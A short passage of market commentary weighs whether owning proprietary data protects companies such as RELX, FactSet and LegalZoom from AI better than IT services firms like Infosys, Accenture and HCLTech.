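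Contracts also make the data owners look safer for now, because a client can usually drop an optional software project sooner than a data subscription. Even if AI were hurting data owners and IT services firms equally, the damage would probably show up first at Infosys.

Accenture is the main exception among companies that sell their staff's time, though its many fixed-price contracts may have delayed any loss of revenue. HCLTech is a smaller exception, since it raised the low end of its growth forecast while Infosys cut its own.

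Unlike the other legal companies, LegalZoom has no large legal database of its own, so its troubles are weak evidence of whether owning data protects a company.

Investors may doubt that owning data protects FactSet as much as it protects RELX. The two companies have grown at about the same rate, but FactSet's share price at the end of September still implied very little long-run growth.
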